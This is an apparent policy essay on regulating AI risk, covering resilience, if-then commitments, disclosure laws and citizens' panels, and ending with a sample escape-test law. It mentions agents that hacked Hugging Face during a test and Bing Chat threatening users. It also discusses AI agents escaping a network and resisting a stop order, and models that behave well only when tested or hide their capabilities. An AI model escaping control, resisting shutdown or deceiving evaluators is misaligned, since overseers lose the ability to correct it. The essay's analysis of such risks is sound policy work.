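In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for preparing society for harm from AI rather than restricting who can build it. Their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must build products, test them and reorganize work before a new ability has much effect. If so, people will have time to notice and fix many problems.

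Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Criminals use phishing emails, for instance, to trick people into giving away passwords. A model can't distinguish a marketing department's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's, so training it to refuse will block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Better email filters, browsers and staff training protect against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

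Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "speculative" for the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. A risk that is speculative in this sense is worth studying, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research, collect reports of AI failures and support joint projects between researchers who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a project in 2023, though it barely narrowed the disagreement.

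They also explain how drastic restrictions could increase the risk, which would reverse the sign in the earlier cost-benefit calculations. For example, a licensing law might leave only three companies able to build advanced models.

- Thousands of products would depend on the same three models, so a criminal who found a flaw in one could attack everything built on it. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for the same reason.
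- Only the three companies' researchers could study the models closely enough to make them safer.
- Defenders might lose access to tools for finding flaws in their own software, while determined attackers trained models of their own.
- If someone leaked a model, a country that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

Each of these could happen, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't show that together they outweigh what a restriction might prevent. They accept that if superintelligence is coming, limiting who has it may even be necessary, and that some of their proposals, such as encouraging the open release of models, could make it harder to control. Most of their other proposals, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, should help whether or not superintelligence is coming.

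The 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary regulation. It defines an extraordinary measure by three features: it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A testing law that a legislature debates and passes has the first feature and perhaps the second, whereas an emergency order against open models has all three.

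They add that restrictions on AI would be hard to enforce. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great expense, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They acknowledge that those months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair their systems.

Resilience works best against harm that people can survive and learn from, such as cyberattacks. Like other ways of learning from accidents, it offers much less protection against a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from using AI, and think that a system which takes commands too literally would fail in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so an AI system can harm outsiders before anyone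 deploys it. Better security at the company might still have stopped them, which is a point in favour of resilience.

Governments also have to fund these resilience measures, and so far they have done little. The measures require new laws and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why extraordinary measures look attractive in Washington, and they argue that ordinary policymaking has to improve. That is good advice, but someone who expects a crisis within three years may doubt that policymaking will improve in time.

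### If-then commitments

Another approach is to agree now on a costly measure but impose it only if a test shows that it is needed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay it unless certain safeguards are in place.

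His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The duty applies if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

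Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would make and release a real weapon. Researchers could instead watch novices do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism. They could also have a human expert play the AI's part to learn where advice helps most. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. Developers can leave a margin for error by adding safeguards when a model gets close to the threshold.

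Such a commitment is attractive mainly because people can support it without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year gets protection next year, while someone who never expects one has to accept little more than the cost of testing. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six abilities that might warrant such a commitment. These commitments suit sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents, because it is hard to choose a threshold for those harms in advance.

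In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this interval the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his account of why Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. A company that stopped work in the grey zone would lose business, and he expects most outsiders would accuse it of raising a false alarm.

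Karnofsky also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models had not reached the next threshold, because the old policy implied that the company would have to pause if they had. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure, and the new policy dropped the implied commitment to pause. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own goals and risk reports, and provides for external review.

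Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into giving advice on weapons, because it gave staff in many departments a public target that was ambitious but achievable. He works for the company, which benefits from the looser policy, so readers may discount his case for it. But the pressure he describes is a strong argument for having someone outside the company run the tests. A law that applied to every developer would also prevent domestic competitors from gaining an advantage when one company reported honestly. It would not remove the grey zone, and foreign competitors might still gain an advantage.

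*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, asks readers to imagine what conditions for a pause people would have written in 2020. One plausible condition is that an AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have now met such conditions or come close, so companies should pause. A company could reply that "what looks like" deception includes much harmless behaviour. Without a test written down in advance, there is no good way to settle the argument.

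### Laws that produce evidence

Governments could also respond to weak evidence by requiring companies to produce better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive limits on AI, but it is a reason to introduce disclosure requirements sooner.

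Waiting doesn't reliably produce evidence, because companies hold much of it and often have good reasons to keep it private. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users, and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help the other side in court. A company can therefore end up worse off for looking hard for dangers and writing them down.

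Casper and colleagues want to reverse that incentive. They list 15 goals, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Courts could then compare a company's records with those of its competitors, and a company with few records would look negligent. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and the United States only one. California has since adopted several of them through SB 53.

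Casper and colleagues mainly criticize the demand for a high standard of proof before governments act. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that a risk should meet such a standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues find the milestones in that article too vague to guide anyone. One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, although other researchers had already published such a taxonomy. They also report that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed commercial affiliations, and they compare such calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's.

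The complaint about undisclosed affiliations is fair, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, which are the most likely to be highly committal. So the two groups disagree less about the standard of proof than about what to do until someone meets it. Bommasani and 19 co-authors published another article on evidence-based AI policy in *Science* in 2025, according to the references in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Narayanan, one of the co-authors, also recommends "evidence-seeking policies" in his essay with Kapoor on AI as normal technology.

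Mistakes in process rules do little harm. Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, so a ban based on it might stop harmless models, whereas a registration rule would only require their developers to fill in some forms. Companies object that the information they register might lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is a proper use of evidence.

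But a reporting rule doesn't stop a developer from accurately describing a dangerous model and releasing it the next day. Reports are most useful when small failures come before large ones, because regulators can learn from the small ones. If the first serious failure were an unrecoverable catastrophe, the reports would come too late to help.

### Asking citizens

A citizens' panel is one way for a government to find out how much delay or expense its citizens would accept to reduce a risk, which it can't learn from tests and reports. The organisers choose members by lottery to form a cross-section of the population, give them briefing material and access to experts who disagree, and have facilitators lead the discussion. The members then make recommendations. Unlike poll respondents, they have time to hear objections. Few of them are likely to have a career or company at stake.

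Panels are better suited to questions about trade-offs than to estimating the probability of extinction, which experts have failed to agree on after months of discussion. The organisers also have a great deal of influence, because a panel that hears only about biased hiring software won't discuss loss of control, and one that hears only from Nate Soares may discuss little else. To judge the result, readers need to know how the organisers chose the members, what the members read, whether extreme risks were on the agenda, and how opinions changed. A comparison group that answered the same questions without taking part would help show whether the discussion caused the change.

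Panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers hope that AI could extend public participation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that speak on a person's behalf. All eight researchers are affiliated with Google DeepMind, whose products such policies would cover. Their 746 human participants divided a budget between four AI safety priorities in three ways: they discussed it directly with four AI agents playing other people, sent an agent to discuss it for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

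Most participants preferred to take part themselves, and they changed their views more when they did. They rated having an agent represent them above the single AI. The agents' satisfaction rating was 68 per cent of the way from the single AI's rating to that of direct discussion, and their fairness rating was 82 per cent of the way.

The participants never deliberated with one another, so the experiment was not a citizens' panel. It measured how they felt about the process and how their budgets changed, but not whether their beliefs became more accurate. The published example budget covers privacy, with priorities such as consent and limits on government surveillance, so we can't tell from it how views of extinction would change.

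Anthis and colleagues also measured which agents had the most influence in 5,947 simulated discussions by comparing the budget each simulated person wanted with the one the group adopted. If a person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chose 25 per cent for each priority, the group moved 20 per cent of the money and the similarity was 80. Agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence, and influence also varied with the company whose model an agent ran on. A government that used such agents could give more influence to citizens who knew how to instruct them. The agents might help to collect opinions on many subjects, but nobody should treat their agreement as public consent.

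### A proposal that people can argue about

A legislator can't vote on the claim that advanced AI could escape human control. The table turns that claim into a proposal that combines an if-then commitment with a reporting rule. The details and figures are invented for illustration.

| Part | Proposal | What citizens could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI agent can break out of a sealed computer system and keep a copy of itself running elsewhere after its operator orders it to stop | Whether another ability, such as deceiving its operators, matters more |
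| Test | Outside evaluators instruct the agent to escape from a replica of a company's network, give it good tools, and run 300 attempts | Whether the replica is realistic, and who chooses the evaluators |
| Threshold | One successful escape | Whether this is too strict or too lax |
| Duty | The developer reports the result within 48 hours, and may not release the model or connect it to the internet until a repeat of the test with safeguards produces no escapes | Whether the delay is fair, and whether liability for damage would work better |
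| Cost | $100 million a year to test 20 models, plus the cost of delays | Whether the estimate is right, and who should pay |
| Responsible body | A national testing institute with the legal power to demand access | Whether it is independent, and how companies can appeal |
| Review date | The law expires after two years unless the legislature renews it | Whether two years is too long |

The requirement to test and report is process regulation, so it needs less evidence than the restriction on release does. A legislature could pass the requirement first and add the restriction after seeing some results.

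Citizens can also work out what it would mean if an agent failed all 300 attempts to escape. If its true chance of escaping were 1 in 100 per attempt, it would fail every time in only about 5 per cent of such tests, so the test would almost always catch it. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would fail every time in about 74 per cent of tests (0.999<sup>300</sup>), and the test would usually miss it. An opponent could say that a chance that small isn't worth further testing, and a supporter could answer that a criminal with a copy of the model could try thousands of times.

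The cheaper part of the proposal, testing, can be justified without the threat of extinction, even to someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Testing costs $100 million a year, so it pays for itself if, once every ten years, it prevents a hack that would have done $1 billion of damage.

If delays raised the total cost to $2 billion a year, the law would have to prevent two such hacks every year, which is much harder to believe. Its supporters might then argue that it also reduces the risk of extinction. With the earlier value of $80 quadrillion for everyone's lives, the law would be worth its cost if it lowered the annual risk of extinction by 1 in 40 million, but no test could show whether it did. The law could even raise the risk, because delays might move the work to less careful developers.

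Even the most precise version of the proposal depends on the abstract argument in three places. The test measures whether an agent can escape when told to, but the claim that it would escape unasked, because keeping control helps with most goals, is still a general premise. Getting from an escape from one network to a permanent loss of control over AI requires another premise, because people might find the copy and delete it. And if today's models fail every attempt, the case for passing the law now depends on a forecast that later models will succeed.

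Evaluators could test the first premise by checking whether agents stop ordinary tasks when told to. But an agent that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, and repeating the test won't solve that problem. People who fear superintelligence will find the proposal too weak, because the system they worry about most would be best able to hide what it can do.

The legislature can make the review more useful by stating in advance which results would suggest the law needs changing. If a model passes the test and later escapes in ordinary use, the test is too easy and needs replacing. If several models fail but outside evaluators find that existing safeguards contain them easily, the restriction on release is probably too strict. If no model comes close to escaping in two years, the institute could test fewer models or test less often. Supporters of the full programme would then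 have to explain why they expected the next two years to be different.
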